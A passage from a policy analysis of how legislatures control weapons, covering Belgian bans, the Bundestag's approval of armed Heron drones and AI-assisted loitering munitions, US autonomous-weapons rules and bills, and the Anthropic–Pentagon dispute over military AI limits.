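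Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets over a wide area, were a harder case because Belgium had both produced and stockpiled them. The Senate approved a ban in July 2005 and the lower house in February 2006, according to JURIST's *Belgium first country to ban cluster bombs* (2006). The arms industry lobbied against the ban. The law set a deadline of 9 June 2009 for destroying the stocks (Cluster Munition Coalition, 2009), and in 2007 parliament also banned investment in companies that make the weapons.

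Unlike a budget restriction, an outright ban does not expire, and a later government needs a new law to lift it. Inspectors can count shells in a depot, and a deadline for destroying them leaves little room for interpretation. Belgium acted first, and international treaties in 1997 and 2008 committed other countries to similar bans.

But the bans did little to weaken Belgium's defence, because it has no hostile neighbour and allies who kept such weapons still protected it. In 2007 parliament also voted unanimously to ban depleted uranium munitions. According to the Campaign Against Depleted Uranium, members deleted one word at the last minute so that the law would not cover the American nuclear bombs stored at the Kleine Brogel air base. Countries nearer to Russia have recently decided that the bans are too risky for them. In 2025 the parliaments of Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania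 all voted to leave the mine treaty.

### The same features in AI software

The table sets the six cases beside AI software that selects or proposes targets.

| Weapon or activity | What outsiders could see | Own budget line | What rivals did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-satellite missile | Every test in space | Yes | Soviet Union paused its tests | Ban held until the Pentagon cancelled the missile |
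| Binary chemical shells | Factories and deliveries | Yes | Soviet Union kept its stocks, then agreed to halt production | Production delayed, then ended by agreement |
| Nuclear tests | Every sizeable explosion | Yes | Russia and France paused | Testing stopped, even after the legal ban ended |
| Low-yield warhead research | Almost nothing | No | Russia kept small warheads | Repealed after ten years |
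| Trident submarines | Hulls and shipyards | Yes | Other nuclear powers kept theirs | Approved twice |
| Belgian mines and cluster munitions | Depots and factories | Not needed for a ban | Allies kept theirs; no direct threat | Still in force |
| AI targeting software | Little beyond the drone or screen that runs it | Sometimes | Russia and others use it in war | Undecided |

AI software most resembles low-yield research, the case in which control failed. Technicians can copy a targeting model onto a thousand drones without building anything or changing how the drones look. They can test the model on stored images, and even a flight test may look like an ordinary drone flight.

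Updates to AI models create a problem that shells did not, because a new version can behave differently from the last one. After the GAO found that the canister parts Marquardt had delivered met the contract's specifications, the next canister of the same design raised no new question. The Pentagon wants new models in service within 30 days of release, so under a 60-day wait like the one for chemical shells, the certified version could be out of date before anyone was allowed to use it.

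Software also gives new abilities to equipment that a legislature approved long ago, as in the 2008 satellite shot, which used a missile bought for another purpose. A legislature that voted for reconnaissance drones may later find that an update, paid for as routine maintenance, lets the drones identify targets for artillery.

A condition on a rival's conduct would be hard to apply to military AI. American radar could detect a Soviet anti-satellite test, but investigators who recover a drone's wreckage may not be able to tell whether a pilot or the software chose its target. Even the reported Ukrainian case of drones killing without an operator relies on the supplier's account. Legislators who expect rivals to cheat on a ban without being detected have less reason to accept one.

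These differences are smaller where the software is tied to something a legislature can already count or fund separately. An autonomous interceptor needs a launcher and ammunition, and both appear in a budget. Maven is getting its own budget line, so Congress could withhold the program's money until officials report on its performance, as it did with the Bigeye bomb. But that condition would not apply if a military service bought the same language model through a general software contract.

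## The Bundestag and armed drones, 2012 to 2026

The Bundestag's budget committee must approve each large defence contract before the government signs it, so members of parliament routinely vote on individual weapons. They have used this procedure for two kinds of armed drone. They argued for about ten years over whether five Heron TPs, large reconnaissance drones that a crew flies from the ground, should carry missiles. In February 2026 they approved thousands of loitering munitions whose software proposes targets, about five months after setting aside the first money for them.

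### The 25-million-euro rule

The defence ministry needs the budget committee's approval for any contract worth more than 25 million euros. According to Xpert.Digital, it sends its case to the finance ministry, which drafts the proposal for the committee's members. The rule dates from the early 1980s, after the cost of the Tornado combat aircraft had run out of control, and originally had a threshold of 50 million Deutschmarks. It covers both the regular defence budget and the special fund created after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

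Rearmament has filled the committee's agenda. Chomsky, in *Bundestag budget committee approves €50 billion funding for 30 Bundeswehr modernisation projects*, counts 103 approvals worth nearly 83 billion euros in a record year, including 50 billion euros released on 17 December 2025. In August 2025 Annette Lehnigk-Emden, who headed the Bundeswehr's procurement office, reopened the debate over the threshold, according to Table.Media's *25 million euro threshold* (2025). A higher threshold would save officials time, but members would no longer see the smaller contracts. The committee still uses the rule. On 4 November 2026 it approved six proposals worth almost 1.5 billion euros, according to hartpunkt's *1,5 Milliarden Euro* (2026).

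The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 30. Sitzung* (2026), the agenda for 25 February 2026, shows how little attention members can give to any one weapon. The two framework contracts for loitering munitions were items 10 and 11 of 25, on a list that also included the files of former chancellor Gerhard Schröder and aid for shipping companies. Each party names a rapporteur to study a proposal for the others, and the same five members were responsible for all eight defence items that day, which also included a ship-defence missile, satellite communications and sonar for naval helicopters. Officials had classified one of the two drone proposals as restricted, which limits what members can say about it in public.

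The defence committee also discusses the proposals. Its agenda for 8 July 2026, the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 31. Sitzung* (2026), included a change to a large contract for the Bundeswehr's computing services. A German ministry that bought a language model through a general software contract would therefore still need parliamentary approval if the contract was large enough, though members might not realize that it included the model. The budget committee, which has about 40 members and normally meets in private, decides on the money, and the full Bundestag does not vote on the contract.

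The budget committee can refuse a proposal, postpone it, or approve it with conditions in a *Maßgabebeschluss*, a binding resolution. In one case members required the ministry to hold a competition for fuel containers instead of buying them from a single supplier, according to Großwald's *Bundestag Budget Committee Clears Four Bundeswehr Procurements, Including F123 Anti-Submarine Systems*. The Bundestag cannot set such conditions on missions, because it cannot amend a mandate. Members therefore have more say over the terms of a weapons purchase than over the terms of a deployment abroad.

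### Ten years over five aircraft

From 2010 the Bundeswehr flew an unarmed drone, the Heron 1, over Afghanistan. In 2012 the defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, a Christian Democrat, began arguing publicly for armed drones. He regarded weapons as ethically neutral and thought only their use could be right or wrong. Supporters also argued that the crew of an unarmed drone could watch an ambush for hours without being able to help the soldiers under attack, who had to wait for a jet.

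Many Germans associated armed drones with the American killing of suspected militants in Pakistan and Yemen, which relied partly on a relay station at the US air base in Ramstein, Germany. Opponents feared that Germany would gradually adopt the same practice, that governments would use force more readily if no pilot was at risk, and that armed drones would lead to weapons that fire on their own.

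After the 2013 election, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats agreed to examine the legal and ethical questions before buying armed drones. De Maizière's successor, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed in 2014 that Germany buy drones that could carry weapons and that the Bundestag decide, mission by mission, whether to arm them. In January 2016 the ministry chose the Heron TP, made by Israel Aerospace Industries. A lawsuit by an American competitor delayed the contract until 2017. The Social Democrats blocked the contract in the budget committee shortly before that year's election because it included preparations for arming the drones.

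The next coalition agreement, between the same parties, separated the decision to acquire drones from the decision to arm them. In June 2018 the budget committee released about 900 million euros to lease five Heron TPs that could carry missiles, but it did not approve any missiles. The coalition promised a thorough debate on law and ethics before a decision on arming. This gave the Bundeswehr a better reconnaissance drone without settling the dispute over armed drones. It also made a later refusal harder to defend, since Germany would be paying for aircraft built to carry weapons and leaving them unarmed.

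The ministry began the promised debate in May 2020, moving the events online because of the pandemic. It published its report on the subject that summer, and the defence committee held a public hearing in October. The ministry promised that a soldier would decide on every use of a weapon and that Germany would not carry out illegal killings.

By December, the Social Democrats' defence spokesman, Fritz Felgentreu, thought the party had discussed the question long enough to approve armed drones. The party's co-leader, Norbert Walter-Borjans, argued that the line between protecting soldiers and killing by joystick was very thin and that the public debate had not gone far enough. The party's parliamentary group refused to decide, and Felgentreu resigned as spokesman. The Christian Democrats complained that no amount of debate would satisfy the Social Democrats. The group's refusal ended any chance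 of arming the drones before the 2021 election.

The Social Democrats won that election and formed a government with the Greens and the Liberals. In November 2021 the three parties agreed to allow armed drones under binding and transparent conditions. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine came three months later, so it does not explain why the Social Democrats dropped their opposition, although it probably sped up the final decision. On 6 April 2022, after the defence committee had backed the plan, the budget committee released about 150 million euros to arm the Heron TP.

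Under the conditions of the approval, a person must decide on each shot, and the Bundeswehr may use the drones in armed missions abroad only with a Bundestag mandate. The coalition also rejected extrajudicial killings and weapons entirely outside human control. The budget committee had helped decide how soldiers may kill, although its formal task was to release money.

Those conditions applied to German missions. In October 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel, the defence ministry agreed to let Israeli forces use up to two of the leased drones, which were in Israel for training German crews. The Bundestag did not vote on this because no German soldiers were going into action.

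### The loitering munitions

Members of the budget committee helped to start the next purchase. In September 2025 they amended the government's draft budget to provide up to 150 million euros for an "AI-optimised" network of reconnaissance and strike drones, according to Calibre Defence's *Bundeswehr’s 45th Panzer Brigade to get loitering munitions*. The money was for the brigade Germany is building up in Lithuania, and members wanted a contract signed by the end of that year.

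The Bundeswehr had already bought test drones from two German start-ups, Helsing and Stark Defence. Helsing's HX-2 weighs 12 kilograms and takes off from a catapult, while Stark's larger Virtus takes off vertically. In trials in October 2025, all 17 HX-2 test flights succeeded, while the Virtus missed its target in all four attempts, according to DroneXL (2026). A briefing from Kyiv reported that Russian jamming had cut the HX-2's hit rate in combat to 36 percent, which Helsing denied.

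On 25 February 2026 the budget committee approved first orders of about 268 million euros each from Helsing and Stark Defence. The defence ministry had also sought framework contracts, which set the terms for later orders without obliging it to place them. These would have allowed total orders of about 4.3 billion euros. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* gives a figure of up to 4.4 billion. The committee capped orders at 1 billion euros per company. In April it approved a similar contract with Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker.

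| | Helsing HX-2 | Stark Virtus | Rheinmetall FV-014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee approval | 25 February 2026 | 25 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 |
| First order | About 268 million euros | About 268 million euros | About 300 million euros |
| Drones in first order | 4,300 | 2,200 | About 2,500 |
| Framework the ministry sought | 1.46 billion euros | 2.86 billion euros | About 2.4 billion euros |
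| Cap before a new vote | 1 billion euros | 1 billion euros | Apparently the same |

The first orders work out to about 62,000 euros for each HX-2 and 122,000 for each Virtus. Part of the money may pay for ground stations and training, as in the Rheinmetall contract, so the drones themselves may cost less.

The committee also required the ministry to report on the purchases. According to Defense News, the ministry can cancel a contract if the drones fail their qualification tests, and further orders depend on the systems proving mature. These safeguards matter because the ministry wanted to save time by training soldiers during the tests, rather than after them as it normally would.

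Press accounts disagree about when the ministry needs another vote. Großwald reports that members must approve every further order, and Defense News that additional purchases need lawmakers' agreement. But Table.Media's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) and Tassev's *Frische Milliarden für Rheinmetall* (2026) report that the new vote is required at the 1-billion-euro ceiling. The dpa report in StratPost's *German MPs Approve €540M Drone Buy* is consistent with both accounts, since it says only that the ministry must report back before parliament approves further purchases.

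Table.Media's version is more likely, because a cap would have little purpose if every order needed a vote anyway. The other version may reflect a procedure the committee uses elsewhere, since at the same meeting it had to decide on a first order under an existing framework for thermal imagers. If Table.Media is right, the ministry can order roughly 730 million euros' worth of additional drones from each start-up without a new vote, nearly three times the value of the first order.

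Rheinmetall had missed the first round because it had no working demonstrator in time for the Bundeswehr's tests. DefenseMirror's *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army's Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract* reports that the committee approved the company's framework on 15 April. About two weeks earlier, members had not yet learned the prices or quantities, according to *Der Spiegel*, as cited by Tassev. Rheinmetall (2026) announced on 22 April that it had signed the contract and would begin deliveries in the first half of 2027, after qualification tests.

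The start-ups' drones were still in testing that autumn. *Loitering Munition* (hartpunkt, 2026) reports that the Bundeswehr apparently completed a first series of live strikes successfully in September, and that it expects at least 25 percent of the drones to hit their targets in combat. At a 25 percent hit rate, each hit would take an average of four drones, or about 250,000 euros' worth of HX-2s. On 29 October the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said that technical qualification was a few weeks from completion and that the warhead was still in testing (Knauth, *Pistorius: Qualifizierung der Kamikazedrohnen steht bevor*, 2026). He still expected the brigade in Lithuania to receive the drones from 2027.

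### What members argued about

Committee minutes are not public, so evidence of what members discussed comes mostly from the conditions they set and their remarks to reporters. Money was the main subject. The members who proposed the cap warned of "billions in de facto budget commitments" if parliament gave up control, according to a Reuters report quoted by DroneXL. Andreas Schwarz, the Social Democrats' rapporteur, told AFP's *German MPs approve military drones deal with start-ups Stark, Helsing* (2026) that the whole programme would cost about 9 billion euros over several years. He told Defense News that having three suppliers would let lawmakers and defence officials direct later money to the best drones.

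The most heated dispute was about Peter Thiel, the American investor who co-founded Palantir and holds a stake in Stark. The Greens' rapporteur, Sebastian Schäfer, demanded clarity about Stark's owners and suggested it replace Thiel with another investor. Another Green, Jeanne Dillschneider, argued that Thiel openly rejected democracy and that the government could not explain how much influence he had. Stark stated that he owned less than 10 percent and had no access to technical details and no say in operations. Pistorius accepted a written assurance, and the committee's conditions did not mention Thiel. The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats approved the contracts, while the Greens and the Left criticized them (Connor and Shelton 2026, *Germany news*).

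Members also considered technical maturity, since they knew about the failed Virtus trials. They responded with cancellation clauses and reporting duties, but still gave Stark the same first order as Helsing. Stark's supporters could argue that its drone was at an earlier stage and that a second supplier would protect Germany if Helsing's product performed poorly.

Autonomy hardly figured in the public argument. Before the vote, the Informationsstelle Militarisierung, an anti-militarist research group, complained that there was almost no political debate about Germany's first purchase of dedicated attack drones beyond whether they worked (IMI 2026). The group opposes such weapons on principle, but the press coverage supports its complaint. None of the reported conditions limits what the drones' software may do or specifies how an operator must check a proposed target.

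Defense News describes an arrangement in which the drone's software analyses sensor data and proposes targets, an operator clears an attack, and the drone then locks on and strikes. If operators keep that role, the drones are not autonomous weapon systems, because a person chooses each target. The Heron TP decision had established the same principle in 2022, so members may have thought that they had already settled the question. But an operator who accepts a machine's proposals has a different task from a crew that searches for targets itself, and the Heron TP debate did not cover that difference. Manufacturers may also use "autonomous" more loosely. Rheinmetall applies the word to its FV-014 drone, although the Defense News account covers loitering munitions in general.

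The two debates also took place under different threats. In 2012 German soldiers were fighting insurgents in Afghanistan, and opponents of armed drones associated them with targeted killings. In 2026 members were equipping a brigade that might have to face Russian tanks. Schwarz, whose party had long resisted armed drones, told Defense News that Germany had to respond to the world as it was. The change in threat explains why members wanted the drones quickly, but not why they attached conditions to the price and none to the software.

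### What a purchase vote controls

A budget committee can control how much the armed forces buy, from whom and how soon. Its leverage is strong because the ministry cannot sign a large contract without its approval. It can also require evidence before releasing more money, such as a hit rate, which officials can measure and report. This control works best while the Bundeswehr has few drones. Once the brigade in Lithuania depends on them, members who are unhappy with the results will find it harder to stop the programme without weakening the brigade's defences.

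The committee has less control over how a weapon changes after the vote. The contracts contain an innovation clause that requires the makers to keep the technology up to date, as Table.Media's *How the Bundeswehr wants to keep its combat drones up to date* (2026) also reports. This helps soldiers, because Russian jammers may defeat a fixed design within months. But an update could also let the drone attack without waiting for an operator, and the ministry would not need a new vote as long as its orders stayed below the cap. Even a separate contract for such an update might not reach the committee, because it could cost far less than 25 million euros.

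The rule did not prevent members from dealing with this. In 2022 they had tied money for the Heron TP's missiles to human control, and in 2026 they could have required the defence ministry to return to them before any update reduced the operator's role. Such a condition would be harder to enforce than a spending limit, because the ministry's accountants can add up its orders, but somebody has to notice and report a software change. Members would also have to agree on which changes matter, since Helsing's engineers may make many adjustments to the guidance software for each one that affects who chooses the target.

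Approval to buy a weapon also does not authorize its use. A mandate for a mission abroad would still have to cover the loitering munitions, and the government could request a mandate without them. The 2025 budget text tied the drones to "national and alliance defence". Calibre Defence interprets this as a sign that parts of the Social Democratic Party would still oppose using them on other missions, and notes that nobody had publicly settled whether soldiers could take them along to free hostages or protect an evacuation. The budget wording probably would not stop a later government from sending them on such missions. If one ended as quickly as the Libyan evacuation, no member would have voted on using the drones there.

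## What legislatures have decided about autonomous weapons

The Bundestag members who approved Germany's loitering munitions put no conditions on the software, and most other legislatures have also left autonomy to their defence ministries. Pentagon officials wrote the most detailed rules. Congress has required reports on how the Pentagon applies them, and in 2026 the defence committees of both chambers tried to write more of the rules into law.

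### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not ban the weapons. In 2018 American diplomats told United Nations talks in Geneva that "appropriate" was a flexible term, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. An officer can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to launch a weapon, without approving each shot.

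Autonomous weapons need a senior review on top of the usual weapons reviews. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must all approve a system before formal development begins. Before the armed forces field it, a similar group must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, the officials check that the weapon will operate only for the time and in the area its commander intends, that testers have tried it in realistic conditions, and that lawyers have cleared it. This process is close to capability approval, but no legislator takes part.

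Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected;
- supervised defences that protect crewed bases, ships or vehicles from sudden or massed attacks by missiles, drones and other equipment;
- supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles in the same way;
- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

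There are sensible reasons for these exemptions. Ships have carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles since the 1980s, and a crew with only seconds to react can't approve each burst. But the first exemption also covers drones that guide themselves to a target the pilot has chosen, as most AI-guided drones in Ukraine seem to do.

The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, for an urgent military need. Steve Feinberg held that power in 2026.

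The directive's main weakness as a limit is that the people it restrains can rewrite it. Trump did not need anyone's agreement when he told the defence secretary in June 2026 to update it within 90 days. Supporters of this arrangement can reply that officials have used their freedom responsibly, since the 2023 version kept the review and set up a working group to advise on it. Officials can also adapt a directive to new technology faster than Congress can amend a law. The case for this arrangement is strongest while the Pentagon's leaders want the limits.

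### What Congress has enacted

Congress has responded to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons mainly by requiring notifications and reports. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days when it changes the directive and to explain why. The act for fiscal 2025 requires an annual report through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that officials have approved or fielded, including those that received a waiver. The act for fiscal 2026 also requires the Pentagon to notify the committees of each waiver within 30 days.

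All these duties apply after the decision. Congress demanded 15 days' notice before the 1985 anti-satellite test, which gave members time to object. Under the waiver rule, by contrast, the armed forces could field a weapon for an urgent need and use it for four weeks before the committees heard about it, too late for members to prevent its first use. Late notice still shows the committees how often officials use the exception, and a long list of waivers would be a good reason to tighten the law.

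The act for fiscal 2025 also made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but the provision contains no prohibition or penalty. The act for fiscal 2026 tells the Pentagon to create an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials to draft policy on evaluating advanced AI and reducing its risks, according to LawAI, a legal research group. It also requires a standard way to assess the AI models the department uses and guidelines for buying new ones. Congress left it to officials to write these standards.

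### The Senate committee's framework

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027, which it finished on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft as a regulatory framework that largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons. The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology but requires it to preserve human judgment.

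The framework would write the directive's test of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It would also require the armed forces to design and use the systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Neither phrase is precise. The committee tried to give them content by listing what each system must have:

- a way for operators to supervise it;
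- a method of intervening or ending an attack;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in control;
- records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

The systems would also have to comply with international law, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's own policy. The framework would make the review required by the 2023 directive a legal duty, which may be its most important effect. Officials could no longer abolish the review by revising the directive. A later president would need an act of Congress, as George W. Bush did to lift the ban on research into small nuclear warheads.

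The duty to keep records of target selection would make investigations easier. Nine months after the strike on the school in Minab, accounts still differed over how the site got onto a target list and who had checked it. Records of the data and logic behind that list could narrow the disagreement, if the duty also covered planning software and investigators could see the records.

The requirements for intervention and manual control are harder to apply. When jamming cuts the link to one of Ukraine's self-guiding drones, nobody can take over. If every system must allow intervention until impact, the armed forces could not use such a drone where jamming makes it most useful. A looser reading, requiring only controls that work while the link does, would permit the drone but offer much less protection once the link fails.

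The Pentagon's chief testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, would have to make sure that systems work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The administration had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. If Congress made that cut, the testing rule may produce little more than paperwork. The committee also wanted a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would be useful because commanders may otherwise treat a near miss as luck and never report it, but it would not stop anyone from using a weapon that has failed.

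The committee's framework would ban the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, a rule that Democrats and a Republican had proposed in 2023. This is the clearest limit in the framework, but it requires the least change from the Pentagon, which already wants people to make that decision. The rule does not cover software that helps choose nuclear targets.

The text came largely from Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, and Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate panel that handles defence spending. They introduced their bill on 8 June, and the Republican majority accepted its text two days later. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the committee approved the whole $1.14 trillion defence bill by 18 votes to 9. That bill also covered matters as varied as ships and dividends for defence contractors, so the vote is weak evidence of support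 for the AI rules.

*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of open disagreement between Congress and the Pentagon, in which members were frustrated that officials were ignoring their concerns. That may explain why Republicans who favour autonomous weapons agreed to put the Pentagon's policy into law, as they may have wanted a say when officials change the rules.

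### The House and targeting software

The House committee focused on a gap in Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons but not the software that proposes targets. Its draft would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change".

Maven is not now subject to the senior review, but the committee's wording, which covers systems that "materially influence" decisions about force, would almost certainly bring it within the directive. The same wording might also cover a program that schedules refuelling aircraft, since the schedule can determine which targets are within reach. Officials would have to decide which systems the wording covers, and they would have an incentive to interpret it narrowly.

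The House committee would leave the content of the new rules to the Pentagon. A subcommittee draft published by the House Armed Services Committee lists the update as section 1513. The section before it would create a framework for deploying AI models quickly, and another would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Members therefore wanted the Pentagon to adopt models faster and control them better. These aims can conflict, because if officials have to review every new model before it helps to plan strikes, they will struggle to meet the 30-day deadline for putting newly released models into service, set in the Pentagon's January strategy.

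The Senate framework is stronger on weapons because it lists requirements in the law itself. The House text covers more, including software that already had a large role in the Iran war, but it leaves more to officials. Congress could combine the two by applying the Senate's list to the systems the House wanted to cover. A record of target selection would matter at least as much for Maven as for a drone.

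### Four rival bills

Democratic senators also introduced their own bills. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes the provision that Mark Kelly of Arizona added to the defence bill to keep authority over lethal force with people. The Senate committee adopted substantial parts of the bill Kelly had worked on with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, introduced on 2 June, would have gone beyond the committee's nuclear rule by also banning the use of AI to target nuclear weapons.

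Elissa Slotkin's bill would bar the Pentagon from killing with an autonomous weapon without a person's authorization, using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, or letting AI launch a nuclear weapon. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text is less specific than the other Democratic proposals about protecting Americans from domestic surveillance.

Adam Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, is the most detailed of the four and would turn much of the directive into law. The same officials would have to approve a system before development and again before fielding. The exemptions are also nearly the same, but a supervised air defence system would lose its exemption if it might fire over densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. Officials would then have to certify that it can tell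 military targets from civilians and civilian objects. Autonomous defences against drones are most useful over cities, so the bill would require a review for some of the systems that commanders most urgently want.

Schiff also wrote a rule that a drone whose communications link fails or deteriorates may attack only targets that an authorized operator has already selected. The 2012 directive had a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons, and Schiff would extend it to autonomous ones. A drone could finish its dive on a chosen tank after jamming begins, but a drone that had lost its link could not search a road for a tank to attack. The rule is easier to apply than a general requirement for intervention, because engineers can test a system for compliance before it enters service.

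The bill also covers software updates, which the German budget committee did not address. A new version of an approved weapon would need a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating conditions "materially differ" from those of the old one. Pentagon officials would decide which differences are material. For a drone whose maker updates its guidance every few weeks, they would probably have to set a threshold, such as any change in the objects the software may classify as targets.

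The bill would require the Pentagon to name an accountable commander for each attack or class of attacks, however much AI contributed to choosing the target. This would be the highest-ranking commissioned officer with authority over the system. Naming one officer prevents everyone involved from blaming the software. But a general responsible for thousands of strikes cannot examine each one, and because the bill allows accountability for a whole class of attacks, one officer could be named for an entire campaign.

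Under one of the weaker provisions in Schiff's bill, testers "may" check whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and reject a recommendation, but they are not required to. Lack of time was the main complaint about the Iran campaign.

The HALO Act would give the executive a stricter approval process, but Congress would not vote on individual weapons. The other three proposals would set rules for what the Pentagon may build and use, also without a vote on any particular system. Schiff's reviews would produce a signed decision at two fixed points, and a later Congress could add its own vote after either one.

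### The compromise text of December 2026

By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill. In *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, Cooper and Burke (2026) compared it with the Senate committee's text, the only Senate version available to them. Negotiators for the two chambers then wrote a compromise, which the House committee published on 8 December. It is 4,110 pages long, according to Smith (2026) in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*. The House planned to take it up at once, while the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including money to keep the government open.

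It is not yet clear whether the Senate's framework or the House's extension of the directive survived the negotiations, but some narrower provisions on autonomy did. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections that, judging by their titles, set standards for networked, autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, set operational autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels, and require a plan and report on Army-style reconnaissance formations built around drones.

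Congress used stronger tools elsewhere in the same bill. The Space Force is developing interceptors to destroy missiles from orbit. Under the compromise, Smith reports, the Pentagon may not award a contract for their full-rate production until the armed services committees have received certain information. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), as the committee sent it to the full chamber in June, withheld money until the Pentagon delivered a strategy for its ageing land-based nuclear missiles and until an independent analysis of missile defence in space was complete. It also limited officials' travel budgets.

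These conditions resemble the ones Congress put on binary chemical weapons in the 1980s. The Senate's AI framework, as the Arms Control Association describes it, has no comparable restriction on funding. If a contractor delivered a drone without adequate records or fail-safes, the Pentagon would have broken the law, but funding would continue until Congress acted again. Members of Congress could not easily challenge this in court, because judges have been reluctant to hear their lawsuits over war powers.

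The proposed command for drones and other autonomous systems was the one thing that did need approval from Congress. The Arms Control Association reads the Senate text as requiring the command's creation, while the Senate Armed Services Committee describes its bill as "permitting" it. Under either reading, members were approving an organization, and its commander would not need their approval for each weapon it used.

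The table groups the American measures by what they require of officials. It gives the status of the bills and drafts as of the date the committee published the compromise.

| Measure | Status | What kind of rule it is |
|---|---|---|
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | Consent, given by officials |
| Report of changes to the directive | Law | Notice, after the change |
| Annual report on approvals and fielding | Law | Notice |
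| Report of each waiver within 30 days | Law | Notice, after the waiver |
| Senate framework on judgment, fail-safes and records | Committee text; fate unclear | Standard |
| Incident repository | Committee text; fate unclear | Standard for record-keeping |
| Ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Committee text; fate unclear | Standard, in the form of a ban |
| Directive extended to planning and targeting software | House committee text; fate unclear | Standard that officials would write |
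| Schiff's HALO Act | Introduced | Standard, with consent given by officials |
| Slotkin's bill | Introduced | Standard, in the form of bans |
| Kelly and Subramanyam's bill | Partly absorbed into the Senate text | Standard |
| Gillibrand's bill on nuclear targeting | Introduced | Standard, in the form of a ban |
| Command for autonomous systems | Senate committee text | Consent to an organization |

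The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* argued for robust limits in the annual defence act, so that the Pentagon would protect safety and ethics and meet its legal obligations. The act is the obvious place for them, because Congress has passed one every year since 1961 and a president who vetoes it loses everything else in it. For the same reason, leaders of both chambers can drop a disputed provision in private without a separate vote. Members who wanted the AI rules would then have to accept their absence or vote against the whole bill.

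### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While Congress was considering these bills, Anthropic and the Pentagon were still arguing over the company's bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had given Anthropic a deadline to accept "any lawful use", and it had refused. On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation intended mainly for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage or spying.

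Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the best current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. The company knew how often its models failed and did not want them used where a failure could kill people. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for the uses Anthropic feared. They objected to giving a supplier a veto over military operations, because a commander might then have to ask a company's permission during a war.

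OpenAI then reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. The extract it published refers to the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 and allows OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons only where law and policy do not require human control. OpenAI presented this as a firm limit, but it is only as strict as the underlying rules, and the directive permits autonomous weapons that pass the senior review.

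Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, with conflicting results. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

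Neither court had to decide who should set limits on military AI. The cases concern free speech and the government's power to exclude a supplier, so a final victory for either side would leave the question open. If Anthropic wins, other companies can still accept the terms it refused. A government win would give suppliers a strong reason not to ask for limits, though the Pentagon could still choose to adopt limits itself.

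Congress could settle much of the dispute with a general law. A contract for "any lawful use" takes its limits from the law, so any limit Congress enacts would apply to Anthropic, OpenAI and every other supplier. Slotkin's bill would have put versions of both of Anthropic's limits into law. The Senate framework would not have satisfied Anthropic on weapons, because it allows autonomous weapons that meet its standards. But it would have replaced a private negotiation with a public rule, and voters would have known which members were responsible for it.

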